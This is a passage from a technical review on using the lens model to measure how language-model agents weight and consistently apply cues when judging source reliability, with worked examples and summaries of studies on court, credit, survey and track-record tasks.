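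The size of these coefficients depends on how random the agent's choices are as well as on how much it values each cue. Halving the randomness doubles all of them, so an investigator comparing two agents' priorities should compare ratios, such as the coefficient on the label divided by the one on the record. If an agent picks the crested source every time, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite, and some software will print a large, meaningless number. It is better to report that the agent followed the crest in all the pairs, or to use a method that penalizes extreme coefficients.

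Random choices also make effects look smaller. *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to the projoint software for survey experiments, recommends repeating one task to estimate how reliably a respondent answers, then using that estimate to correct the measured effects. If each of an agent's choices has a 10% chance of flipping at random, two answers to the same pair will agree 82% of the time, and a crest that really shifts choices by 20 percentage points will appear to shift them by 16. For an agent that repeats itself exactly, the second version of the task should use a different order or wording.

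The equation needs adjusting when the judgments are yes or no. The study of nurses used a logistic version in which consistency is the standard deviation of the predicted judgments divided by that of the actual ones. A logistic model's predicted probabilities are nonlinear functions of the cues, so the cross terms aren't automatically zero as they are in linear regression, and the investigator should check their size. A linear regression on zeros and ones keeps the equation exact, but it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

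### Similar weights and a high G

Comparing the agent's list of weights directly with the environment's is reasonable, but it doesn't measure what G measures. *Whose Alignment? (2026)*, for instance, uses the lens model to examine whether language models and organizations weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

The cosine is a common measure of similarity between two lists of weights, and it is 1 when the weights have the same proportions. When the cues are uncorrelated and standardized, the cosine equals G. For agent A, which gave most of its weight to labels, both are 0.37. If labels correlated 0.7 with directness and the proportions within each set of weights stayed the same, the cosine would still be 0.37, but G would rise to 0.70 because using labels would partly make up for neglecting directness.

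G measures how well the agent's priorities work in the environment the investigator sampled, while the weights better indicate what would happen if crests stopped correlating with directness. Correlated cues also make the individual weights hard to estimate. If two cues correlate 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are 2.3 times as large as they would be if the cues were uncorrelated. Two runs of the same test may then produce quite different weights but almost the same G.

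### How many sources to test

With standardized, uncorrelated cues, the standard error of an agent's weight is roughly √((1 − R_s²) / (n − k − 1)), where n is the number of cases and k the number of cues. Agent B, the erratic one, has a weight of 0.275 on the past record and an R_s of 0.36. In a test with 200 sources and three cues, the standard error is about 0.07, small enough to show that the agent uses the record. With 30 sources, it is 0.18, too large to be confident that the agent uses the record at all.

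Too few cases also inflate R_s, because the regression fits some of the noise. If an agent rated sources at random, the expected R_s² would be k / (n − 1) for k cues and n cases. R_s would then be about 0.12 with three cues and two hundred sources, but about 0.59 with ten cues and thirty cases, as in Grebstein's study of clinicians. Keeping it to 0.2 takes about 25 cases per cue. Karelaia and Hogarth report that judges in the human studies made 88 judgments on average, but the middle half of the environments ranged from 25 to 91, so many of those studies had too few to estimate weights for a long list of cues.

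The remedy is to test the weights on sources that the regression did not use. The investigator can fit the agent's weights on 150 sources, predict its ratings of the other 50 and correlate the predictions with the ratings. Repeating this for each group of 50 tests every source once. Sources that share an owner or copy from one another should stay in the same group, or the held-out sources won't be independent of those used to fit the weights. The held-out correlations won't satisfy the lens model equation exactly, so they are best reported beside the decomposition from the full set.

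Noisy weights, by contrast, lower the estimate of G. Agent B's true G is 1, but errors in its estimated weights usually distort their proportions. With two hundred sources, a typical estimate of its G is about 0.97. With thirty sources it is around 0.8, and adding seven irrelevant cues lowers it to about 0.5. An investigator could easily conclude that this agent has the wrong priorities when it is only erratic.

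The same problem may affect comparisons among published studies. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average G of 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more, and concluded that people match the environment worse when there are many cues. Estimation error could cause some of that drop. If a person who matched the environment perfectly made 25 judgments, and both R_e and R_s were 0.8, the estimated G would be about 0.95 with three cues and 0.90 with six. This difference is too small to explain the whole drop, but it matters when comparing two agents with similar values of G.

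An investigator needs just as many sources even when the agent judges each one repeatedly. A hundred judgments of each of thirty sources will average out the agent's randomness, but the environment's weights are still estimated from only thirty outcomes. The extra judgments also won't remove any accidental correlation, among those thirty sources, between the listed cues and something the investigator left out.

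### Why an agent's R_s is low

Repeated judgments show how much of the gap between R_s and 1 comes from random variation, how much from the wording or order of the prompt, and how much from a stable rule that the weighted sum doesn't capture. Suppose ratings from two runs of an identical prompt correlate 0.95 across sources, ratings from runs with different wordings and orders correlate 0.75, and the held-out R_s² for single ratings is 0.60.

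| Part of the variance in the ratings | Share | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the listed cues | 0.60 | held-out R_s² |
| Stable, but outside the weighted sum | 0.15 | 0.75 − 0.60 |
| Wording and order of the prompt | 0.20 | 0.95 − 0.75 |
| Random from run to run | 0.05 | 1 − 0.95 |

If an investigator had only repeated the same prompt, they would have attributed 35% of the variance to a stable rule, even though more than half of that 35% came from the prompt.

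The extreme case is an agent running at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at zero it always takes the most likely one, so repeated answers are usually identical. This makes the answers reproducible but not necessarily sound, since an agent that always picks the crest is perfectly reproducible too. Reproducibility also doesn't show that the agent follows a weighted sum of the cues, or that its answers would stay the same if the prompt used "dependable" instead of "reliable".

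To find out what makes up a stable remainder, the investigator can add squares and products of the cues to the regression. For grain sources, the natural candidate is the product of past record and directness. If adding it improves predictions on held-out sources, the agent probably takes the combination into account. The agent may also judge a new broker by its resemblance to one it has seen in an example. *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments* tests for this in people, using a model that mixes rules and similarity. The mix is set by a value from 0 (only rules) to 1 (only similarity). Participants averaged 0.40, so both processes seem to have contributed. The study estimated each person's value with 16-fold cross-validation, which fits the model 16 times, leaving out a different portion of the cases each time.

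A linear model can still estimate an agent's weights well when the agent's rule is mildly nonlinear. In a simulation, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments (2025)* added a nonlinear element to a language model's scores, and a linear model still recovered the main effects with good accuracy when the departures from linearity were moderate. Strong interactions between cues are a more serious problem. Kaufmann and colleagues, citing Einhorn, warn that when cues do not simply add up, it may be impossible to assess the importance of any one cue. For example, an agent that consults a source's record only when the source is an original observer has no single weight on the record.

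A high R_s does not prove that the agent follows a linear rule either. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* does not treat a good fit in unchanging conditions as evidence that a model follows the Bayesian rule, and the same caution applies to weighted sums. A better test is to change the conditions. For example, the investigator could tell the agent that anyone in this market can print a crest, then check whether its weight on crests falls.

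R_s also depends on how much the sources differ. Suppose an agent has an R_s of 0.80 across a wide range of sources. If the investigator tests it only on established sources, whose cues vary half as much, and the rest of the variation in its ratings stays the same, its R_s falls to 0.55 even though the agent is just as steady. Zhu shows this effect in a reliability coefficient that some evaluators have borrowed from educational testing. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had made errors at that rate when it graded science answers, scored 0.5223, and an error-free grader would have scored 0.5231.

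### Omitted cues and G estimated judge by judge

Leaving a cue out of the regression can make a cue the agent ignores look influential. Suppose an agent ignores crests but gives a weight of 0.5 to whether a source publishes its counting method. If crests correlate 0.6 with publishing the method, and neither correlates with the other cues, a regression that leaves out the method will give crests a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. *Two base rates, two weights (2026)* derives the same kind of bias for studies of how judges use background frequencies, and stresses that its size depends partly on how the omitted quantity varies with the included ones, which is a property of the study's design. Changing one cue at a time is especially useful for detecting this bias. If the investigator adds only a crest to a source and the rating doesn't change, the weight of 0.30 must have come from something else.

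The residual correlation C can help identify cues missing from the lens model. *You don't know what this means to me* tested this in memory experiments in which people judged how well they would remember various items. People gave higher judgments to items with personal significance, and did remember them better. Adding personal significance to the lens model lowered C, but adding familiarity from an earlier encounter did not. An investigator of AI agents can test candidate cues the same way, preferably on fresh cases, because some will lower C by chance if enough are tried.

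In *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder argue that the usual way of computing G, which fits two separate regressions for each judge, ignores the structure of the data. Many people judge many items, and some items attract high ratings from everyone for reasons outside the cue list. The researchers propose a hierarchical model that estimates all the judges together. It assumes that the judges' weights vary around a common average and pulls each judge's estimate toward that average. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger when the judge's own data are noisy.

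In their simulations, the hierarchical model recovered the true G more accurately than separate regressions did, especially when the data reflected omitted cues or effects of particular items. They then reanalyzed five datasets in which people predicted their own recall. The two methods differed on these datasets mainly because of shrinkage, which suggests that the separate regressions had overfitted and made people's matching look worse than it was, as in the example of agent B.

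The group's fuller treatment, *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, extends the simulations to omitted interactions and to nonlinear relations that the model misdescribes. The hierarchical estimates were again much more accurate. In applications to judgments of how healthy foods are and to people's predictions of their own memory, the choice of method affected the conclusions, especially when the regression equations were wrong. The criticism is convincing for small samples, and research on teachers supports it. In the simulations in *A more comprehensive more reliable multilevel approach*, the multilevel method also estimated individual teachers' accuracy better than separate calculations for each teacher. But simulations can only show that a method works when the data resemble the simulated data, and a statistical model cannot identify which cue is missing.

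For AI agents, the "judges" might be ten models that all rated the same two hundred sources. If the purpose is to find a model that weights cues badly, shrinkage can hide it. Suppose weights on the label have a standard deviation of 0.10 across models, and one model's estimated weight is 0.50 above the average. The hierarchical model would shrink that difference to about 0.12 with thirty sources and a standard error of 0.18, or to about 0.34 with two hundred sources and a standard error of 0.07. A small test might therefore miss a model that truly relies on the label, so the investigator should also look at the separate estimates and retest any outlier on more sources.

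The hierarchical approach also helps when the investigator wants to compare groups of agents, such as models before and after a change in training. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* explains that estimating each individual's parameters first and then analyzing them as if they were exact can bias the result. A hierarchical model accounts for the uncertainty in those parameters when comparing the groups.

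### What to report

Kaufmann, in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, found that most studies in that field fail to report the data that a later analyst would need to correct for errors of measurement. Evaluations of AI agents often leave out other things too, such as answers that a program could not read. In Zhu's test, 30 of 210 responses produced no usable set of verdicts, and all 30 came from just three questions. A report of a lens model test should state:

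- the exact question, the criterion, who checked the outcomes and how many outcomes each source's score rests on
- the cues, how the investigator coded them, and their averages, spreads and correlations with one another
- where the cases came from, how many there were, which of them share an origin, and whether the model could have met them in training
- the model's version and temperature, the tools it had, and the full text of every prompt
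- the number of runs, wordings and orders, and how many answers were missing or unusable
- the weights on both sides with their margins of error, and whether they come from separate regressions or a hierarchical model
- r_a, G, R_e, R_s and C on the full set, with held-out values of R_e and R_s
- whether these figures describe single ratings or averages, since averaging ten runs would raise agent B's R_s from 0.36 to about 0.77
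- the correlation between identical runs and the correlation between different wordings
- the average and spread of the ratings beside those of the criterion, or for yes-or-no judgments the rate of each kind of error. Zhu's grader accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, a leniency that a correlation would not reveal.

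## Whether errors come from wrong weights or inconsistent use

On average, people lose about as much accuracy by weighting cues wrongly as by applying their weights inconsistently. There is much less evidence on language models, and most of it shows models applying their own weights fairly consistently, although those weights fit the task poorly. The models in these studies decided court cases, rated borrowers and answered surveys, but none judged the reliability of sources. The results therefore suggest what to look for in an agent that does, but don't show whether it would make the same errors.

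### The human record

Karelaia and Hogarth collected half a century of lens model studies. Their 2007 working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, and the version published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The averages given here come from the working paper, so the published ones may differ slightly.

Mean achievement was 0.55, with a G of 0.81, an R_s of 0.80 and an R_e of 0.79. If we ignore C, a judge with these values would have an achievement of 0.51. Correct weights (G = 1) would raise it to 0.63, and perfect consistency (R_s = 1) would raise it to 0.64.

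But the median G was 0.91, well above the mean, because a minority of environments with very poor matching pulled the mean down. For a judge at the medians, correct weights would raise achievement from 0.61 to 0.67, while perfect consistency would raise it to 0.74. Inconsistency is therefore the larger problem in a typical study, which used only two or three cues. With more than three cues, G averaged only 0.71 but R_s was about the same, so correct weights would raise achievement to 0.64, while perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.56.

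Differences in accuracy between environments were also more closely related to weights than to consistency. Achievement correlated 0.77 with G, 0.52 with R_s and 0.40 with R_e. G and R_s varied little with R_e, so people used the available information about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones.

An agent that meets an unfamiliar set of sources usually has many cues and no practice rounds, so it is fairer to compare it with people who also had no practice. In the 67 environments without practice, people had a mean G of 0.70, a mean R_s of 0.77 and a mean achievement of 0.44. In the 186 environments where they could learn, the means were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.60.

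The cues that describe real sources also tend to be correlated, and people handled correlated cues worse. Mean G was 0.89 where cues were uncorrelated and 0.76 where they were highly correlated. Some of this difference arose because tasks with correlated cues usually had more cues. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues, correlated cues were still associated with a lower G in their main analysis, although a second method gave a weaker result (p = 0.072). The drop is surprising because wrong weights reduce G less when cues are correlated.

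Experts had a lower mean G than novices, 0.68 against 0.83, but they also worked on less predictable tasks and had a higher C. After adjusting for both, Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in how well experts and novices matched their weights to the task, but experts applied their weights more consistently. Grebstein's clinicians, whose G rose with training, were therefore an exception.

These averages are a rough benchmark. Laboratory experiments supplied 208 of the environments, and most of those used uncorrelated cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error or dichotomization (reducing a scale to two categories). Both problems can lower correlations even when the judge is no worse.

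### Court decisions and credit ratings

In *Whose Alignment?*, Niklas Weller and Emilio Barkett compared how ten language models and the European Court of Human Rights weighted cues in 1,000 of the court's cases. The cases concerned Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and the court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, access to counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Each model received a structured profile of each case and gave a decision. Weller and Barkett fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, then compared each model's weights with the court's using cosine similarity.

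The cosines ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Three models were above 0.82, and four were near zero or below it. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would match the court. GPT-5.4-mini had coded the cues, which might have given it an advantage, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had not coded them, had a cosine within 0.002 of GPT-5.4-mini's.

Models whose weights were closer to the court's were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation is based on 30 data points from ten models, each measured once under the plain prompt and twice under prompts meant to correct its weights. Points from the same model are not independent, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with 30 separate models.

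A cosine near zero can mean that a model weighted the wrong cues or that it guessed, and in either case it would be right about half the time. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know how well the cues predict the model's own decisions.

Weller and Barkett report such a figure for their second task. They gave five of the models 1,000 applicants from the German Credit Dataset, described by 20 cues such as loan duration, employment and housing, and asked whether each was a good or bad credit risk. Their analysis used 600 applicants, 300 labeled good and 300 labeled bad, so the fourth column of the table can be calculated from the second and third.

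| Model | Applicants rated good | Accuracy | Share of those rated good who were labeled good | AUC | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 73% | 0.930 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 53.5% | 69% | 0.907 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 48.8% | 48% | 0.939 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 48.3% | 49% | 0.930 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 44.2% | 44% | 0.944 | −0.25 |

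AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a regression on the cues predicts the model's decisions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom the model rated good gets a higher score from the regression than one whom the model rated bad. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.94, so the cues predicted the models' decisions very well, but those decisions were right only 44% to 54% of the time. A regression fitted to the labels instead was right 71.5% of the time, so the cues contained useful information. Like agent A, the wheat agent that followed crests, the models appear to have high R_s and low G.

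Random variation could not have lowered accuracy this much. Suppose a model used the regression's weights, rated half the applicants good, and then reversed 7% of its decisions at random. Its AUC could be as high as 0.93, and its accuracy would fall only from 71.5% to about 68%.

AUC differs from R_s because it depends only on the order of the scores, while R_s is a correlation and also depends on how often the model gives each answer. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 both have an AUC of 0.930, but GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of applicants good and DeepSeek-v3.2 only 5.5%. If the regression's scores are normally distributed with equal spread among applicants rated good and those who weren't, that AUC corresponds to a correlation of 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.43 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Much of this difference comes from how rarely DeepSeek-v3.2 rated anyone good, so the 0.43 is not evidence of erratic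 judgment.

The table also suggests that the five models did not all fail for the same reason. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 33 applicants good, and 24 of them were labeled good. Even if all 33 had been labeled good, its accuracy would have been only 55.5%. Its main fault was an overly strict cutoff, an error of level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same problem. Their near-zero cosines are weak evidence of wrong weights, since a regression can't estimate weights well from so few positive decisions. The case for wrong weights is stronger for the other three models because fewer than half of the applicants they rated good were labeled good, which is slightly worse than choosing at random.

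What counts as an error here depends on what the label records. Weller and Barkett treat "good" and "bad" as the bank's own past decisions and cite only the dataset for this. If they are right, low accuracy means that the models disagreed with another judge, the bank's credit officers. But the label probably records an outcome, whether borrowers repaid, because the dataset has long been a standard exercise in predicting who will default. In that case, low accuracy means that the models were wrong about the borrowers.

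The distinction also affects how to interpret individual weights. The attribute that combines personal status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16 in the regression on the labels but averaged 0.08 in the models' decisions. On Weller and Barkett's reading, the models discriminated less than the bank did. On the other reading, they gave less weight to a cue that helped to predict repayment. A lender may want this for legal or ethical reasons, even though it lowers the match with the labels.

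In the credit data, similarity of weights was not reliably correlated with accuracy. The correlation was 0.77 across models and prompts but fell to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. Differences in cutoff may explain part of this, since they change a model's accuracy without changing its weights.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some market researchers now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested this practice in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They took 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini using 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values. They asked both models to answer 15 attitude questions as that person would. The design closely fits the lens model, with the attributes as the cues,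 the real person's answer as the criterion and the language model's answer as the judgment.

On held-out cases, regressions on the attributes predicted 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, 69.5% in Gemini's and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's. The square roots of these figures give an R_e of 0.44 for people and an R_s of 0.83 for Gemini and 0.85 for GPT-5-mini. Yet Gemini's answers correlated only 0.279 with those of the people it stood in for, and GPT-5-mini's only 0.259. Predictions from the regression fitted to people's answers correlated 0.436 with the actual answers.

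The 19% measures how predictable the people in this study are. They did not judge anyone else, so the gap between 73% and 19% does not show that models judge more consistently than people. A good judge of an unpredictable criterion should still be predictable from the cues, because the best guess about a person depends only on what the judge knows. High predictability is a fault in a model meant to simulate a population, because real people with the same profile give varied answers.

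Suchecki and Florès don't report G, but it can be estimated from their figures. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the answer expected of a real person with the same attributes, and GPT-5-mini's correlated 0.55. When that expected answer is a weighted sum of the cues, this correlation equals G × R_s, because the part of the model's answer not explained by its own weighted sum of the cues is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of them. Dividing by R_s gives a G of about 0.71 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini. Both estimates are approximate because all the inputs are averages over 15 questions.

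The main error in the weights was favoring attributes close in meaning to the question. Suchecki and Florès measured this by adding the attributes to the regression in many different orders and averaging how much each one improved the fit. When the question was how responsible people felt for reducing climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54% in Gemini's, but only 25% in people's. When the question was whether government should reduce income differences, a belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% in GPT-5-mini's answers, 48% in Gemini's and 14% in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers to both questions.

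The leading attribute accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers and in both models' answers, so the models did not rely on a single attribute. But the shares for country and personal values differed widely between people and the models. Country accounted for 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers, 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's, while personal values accounted for 37%, 53% and 70%, respectively.

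To test whether repeating the questions would restore the variety missing from the model's answers, the researchers put the 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. Stable differences between personas made up 82.5% of the variance. A weighted sum of the attributes predicts 73.1%, so about 9% was stable but not captured by the sum. The remaining 17.5% was random from run to run. This random variation was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that the attributes left unexplained. It also can't replace real differences between individuals, because it changes with every run.

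As predictions about particular people, the answers also varied too much. Gemini's had 87% of the variance of human answers and GPT-5-mini's had 62%, far too much given correlations below 0.3. Their averages were typically off by 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations, respectively. With these figures, Murphy's formula gives both models a skill score of roughly −0.5, which means that predicting the average human answer for every person would have produced smaller errors.

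A similar preference could affect judgments of sources. "Official" and "verified" are closer in meaning to "reliable" than "passes on other people's counts" is, though the last cue may matter more. An agent that gives too much weight to cues worded like the question would favor the statistics portal because of its crest. The survey study doesn't test this, but an investigator could do so by describing the same valid cue in words closer in meaning to the question or further from it.

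### People and models compared

The table roughly compares the survey study's figures with Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for human judges, using the estimates of G derived above.

| Judges and task | G | R_s | R_e | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all environments | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| People, more than three cues | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| People, no practice | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
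| Gemini 2.5 Flash, survey answers | about 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini, survey answers | about 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The models' low achievement comes mostly from the task, since attitudes are hard to predict from 31 attributes and the models' G and R_s are close to those of people who had many cues or no practice. Compared with people, the models may be somewhat more consistent than the table suggests, because their R_s comes from held-out cases, while many human studies fitted several weights to a few dozen judgments, which inflates R_s. But the tasks are so different that small gaps between people and models mean little. A fair comparison would give both the same cases.

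He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, say that language models often label data more consistently than people do, and suggest that the models' cue weights are more stable. Their experiment instead tested whether a group's level of agreement stayed about the same when a model replaced one human annotator at a time. It did for movie ratings, but the test could not establish equivalence for a set of political fact-checks. Agreement within a group depends on both its members' cue weights and how consistently they apply them, so neither result separates the two.

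*JudgeProfile* (2026) provides better evidence of stable weights. It examined language models that choose the better of two answers, and fitted each model's overall choices to that model's own ratings of specific attributes. Weights fitted to separate halves of one model's judgments agreed closely, with a corrected reliability between 0.91 and 0.99, but weights from different models correlated only 0.61 on average. Giving all the models the same attribute ratings did not bring their weights closer together. If these models all judged the same sources, at least one would have the wrong weights.

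Reproducible weights don't guarantee a high R_s. With enough cases, even the erratic agent B would yield nearly the same weights from each half of its ratings, because its random variation would average out. The fitted weights in *JudgeProfile* correctly predicted 82% of the models' judgments, so the models followed them much of the time, but nearly a fifth of the judgments remain unexplained.

People and models can also show an inconsistency that R_s doesn't capture. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) gave experts and models the same disability assessments and asked them to rate how well the person functioned and decide about long-term assistance. In both groups, the decisions did not follow from the ratings as expected. The models reported more intellectual humility than the experts, but their judgments were no more coherent. An agent that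 judges sources could have the same fault. It might rate the broker's newsletter highest and then buy wheat based on the portal's figure, and an investigator who collected only ratings would miss this.

### What studies of sources have measured

No published study appears to report both G and R_s for a language model that judges sources or other agents. Existing studies of source judgments measure cue influence or reliance instead. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, measure cue influence by crossing past record, evidence quality and independence in a balanced design of eight conditions. This design, like other purely factorial designs, has no criterion, so it cannot yield G.

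*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) has models combine conflicting numerical estimates from several participants in a group conversation. Its Source Preference Index measures how far the model's estimate moves from the average of the other sources toward one chosen source:

index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (chosen source's figure − average of the others)

In the wheat example, the newsletter's and the silo operator's estimates average 44,500 tonnes, and the portal gives 56,000. An agent that answers 50,250 has an index of 0.5 for the portal. Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how accurate the portal is compared with the other two, which the index doesn't measure.

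Laubrock's appendix comes closest to a full lens model analysis, though it concerns the origin or honesty of single texts. In one task, open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Fifteen cues predicted the truth with an R_e of 0.56, while G for the models' answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no validity (r = 0.03). They ignored the most valid cue, the use of words like "I" and "my", which was more common in fake reviews (r = −0.33). Post-training lowered G from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B but raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3.

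For 300 short German chat messages, most of the post-trained models had a negative G, between −0.49 and −0.61 on held-out data. These models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but in this set both were more common in the students' messages. A negative G is worse than ignoring the cues, since reversing every judgment would make the model more accurate. Three hundred messages are few for estimating the weights of 34 cues, but estimation errors would normally pull G toward zero rather than far below it. However, the models all judged the same messages, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

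Laubrock also computed R_s, but the appendix gives no values for it. The results show that these models often had the wrong weights, but not how much accuracy they also lost by using them inconsistently.

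## Recognizing a cue and letting it count

An agent may give a cue little weight because it missed the cue, or because it noticed the cue but made little use of it. Suppose the wheat agent keeps buying on the statistics portal's figure although the broker's newsletter has a far better record. The agent may have overlooked the record, perhaps because the count of 45 out of 50 was buried in a long page, or it may have read the count correctly and followed the portal anyway. A regression gives the past record the same low weight in both cases, so the weight alone can't show which one occurred.

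Two measurements can distinguish these cases. *Cue identification* is whether a model reports a cue correctly when asked about it directly, for instance when asked which source has been right more often. *Cue influence* is how much the model's choice changes when the investigator changes only that cue. The two should be measured in separate conversations, because a model that has just compared two records may give them more weight in its next answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore put every question in a new conversation that contains the whole case and no earlier answers.

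### Two sources exchange records

Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 fictional scenarios and asked 13 language models 48 questions about each. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt includes eight earlier reports from each observer. Later checks showed that one observer was right in 7 of the 8 cases and the other in 4. A second version swaps the observers' records but keeps their current claims, the timing and the quality of their evidence the same.

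To measure identification, the researchers ask which observer had the higher proportion of correct reports. To measure influence, they ask which cabinet the evidence supports better, and compare the answers to the two versions:

shift = share choosing a cabinet when its observer has the 7/8 record − share choosing it when its observer has the 4/8 record

The shift is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the better record and 0 for one that never changes its choice. The table gives the results for the eight strongest models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

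| Model | Names the better source | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All eight models can tell which source has the better record, but they range from never acting on it to always acting on it. Qwen3.8-27B's shift was 0 with no variation when the scenarios were resampled, which means it made the same choice in both versions of all 300. GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time. Occasional misreadings don't explain the low shifts. When the researchers counted only the scenarios in which a model had correctly named the better source in both versions, Claude Opus 4.7's shift was 33.1 and GPT-5.4's was still 6.3. Weak influence isn't necessarily permanent, though,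 since restating the facts in the prompt strengthened it in two Qwen models.

The other five models, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, named the better source between 0% and 87% of the time. The smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, gave no usable pair of choices, so its shift is unknown. The other four shifted by less than 9 points, but the reason is less clear because some of them often missed the cue or failed to answer in the required format.

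A model can score near 100% on the main identification test without reading the records accurately, because a rough impression of which record is better is enough to pass. When both observers had a 7/8 record, GPT-5.4 recognized the tie only 4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 32% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B never. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 almost always recognized it. In a follow-up test, Qwen3.8-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99.5% of the time but gave both counts exactly in only 36% of cases. An investigator should therefore include ties and ask for the counts as well.

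### The odds favor the better source by 4 to 1

Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, because nothing in the scenario establishes where the binder is. Probability theory supplies a standard under a few assumptions, including that every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the agent sees a source's record. A source that has been right k times out of n then has a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) of being right the next time. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule as its standard for how language models should learn from coin tosses. The rule gives 8/10 = 0.8 for the better observer and 5/10 = 0.5 for the other.

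Suppose also that the two cabinets are equally likely at the outset and that the observers make their errors independently. If the better observer reports the upper cabinet and the other reports the lower one, then:

odds of upper to lower = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 4

The top of the fraction is the probability of these two reports if the binder is in the upper cabinet, and the bottom is their probability if it is in the lower one. The report from the observer with the 4/8 record cancels out because it is no more informative than a coin toss.

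At odds of 4 to 1, the better observer is right 80% of the time. A model that has to choose should always follow that observer, and it would then be right 80% of the time too. If it followed the better observer in only 80% of cases, it would be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. In general, the expected percentage of correct choices is 50 plus 0.3 times the shift. Under these assumptions, GPT-6 Sol would be right 80% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 60%, GPT-5.4 52% and Qwen3.8-27B 50%.

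These figures depend heavily on the assumption that both cabinets are equally likely. Each prompt also includes a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, and the question is about where it was at 14:00. An agent that thinks binders rarely move has good reason to favor the cabinet in that record. If it puts the probability of that cabinet above 80% before considering the observers, it should choose that cabinet whichever observer has the better track record, and its shift should be 0.

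The observers' evidence is also weaker than the calculation assumes, because all these prompts omit part of the object's identifier. If there is only an even chance that the better observer's evidence concerns the right binder, the odds fall from 4 to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. A prior probability above 65% would then justify a shift of 0. Qwen3.8-27B may be neglecting the records or relying on the 10:00 record, and we can't tell which from the exchange alone.

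A forced choice also can't show whether a model overrates a good record, because GPT-6 Sol would shift by 100 points whether it took the odds to be 4 to 1 or 400 to 1. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoid this problem by estimating each answer's probability from 200 samples. They gave two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, multiple-choice questions with four options and told them which option a predictor of a stated accuracy favored. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the log-odds of that option, log(p / (1 − p)), by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also gave weak sources too much influence, moving toward the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which random guessing would achieve.

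### Independence and the idea of a fixed weight

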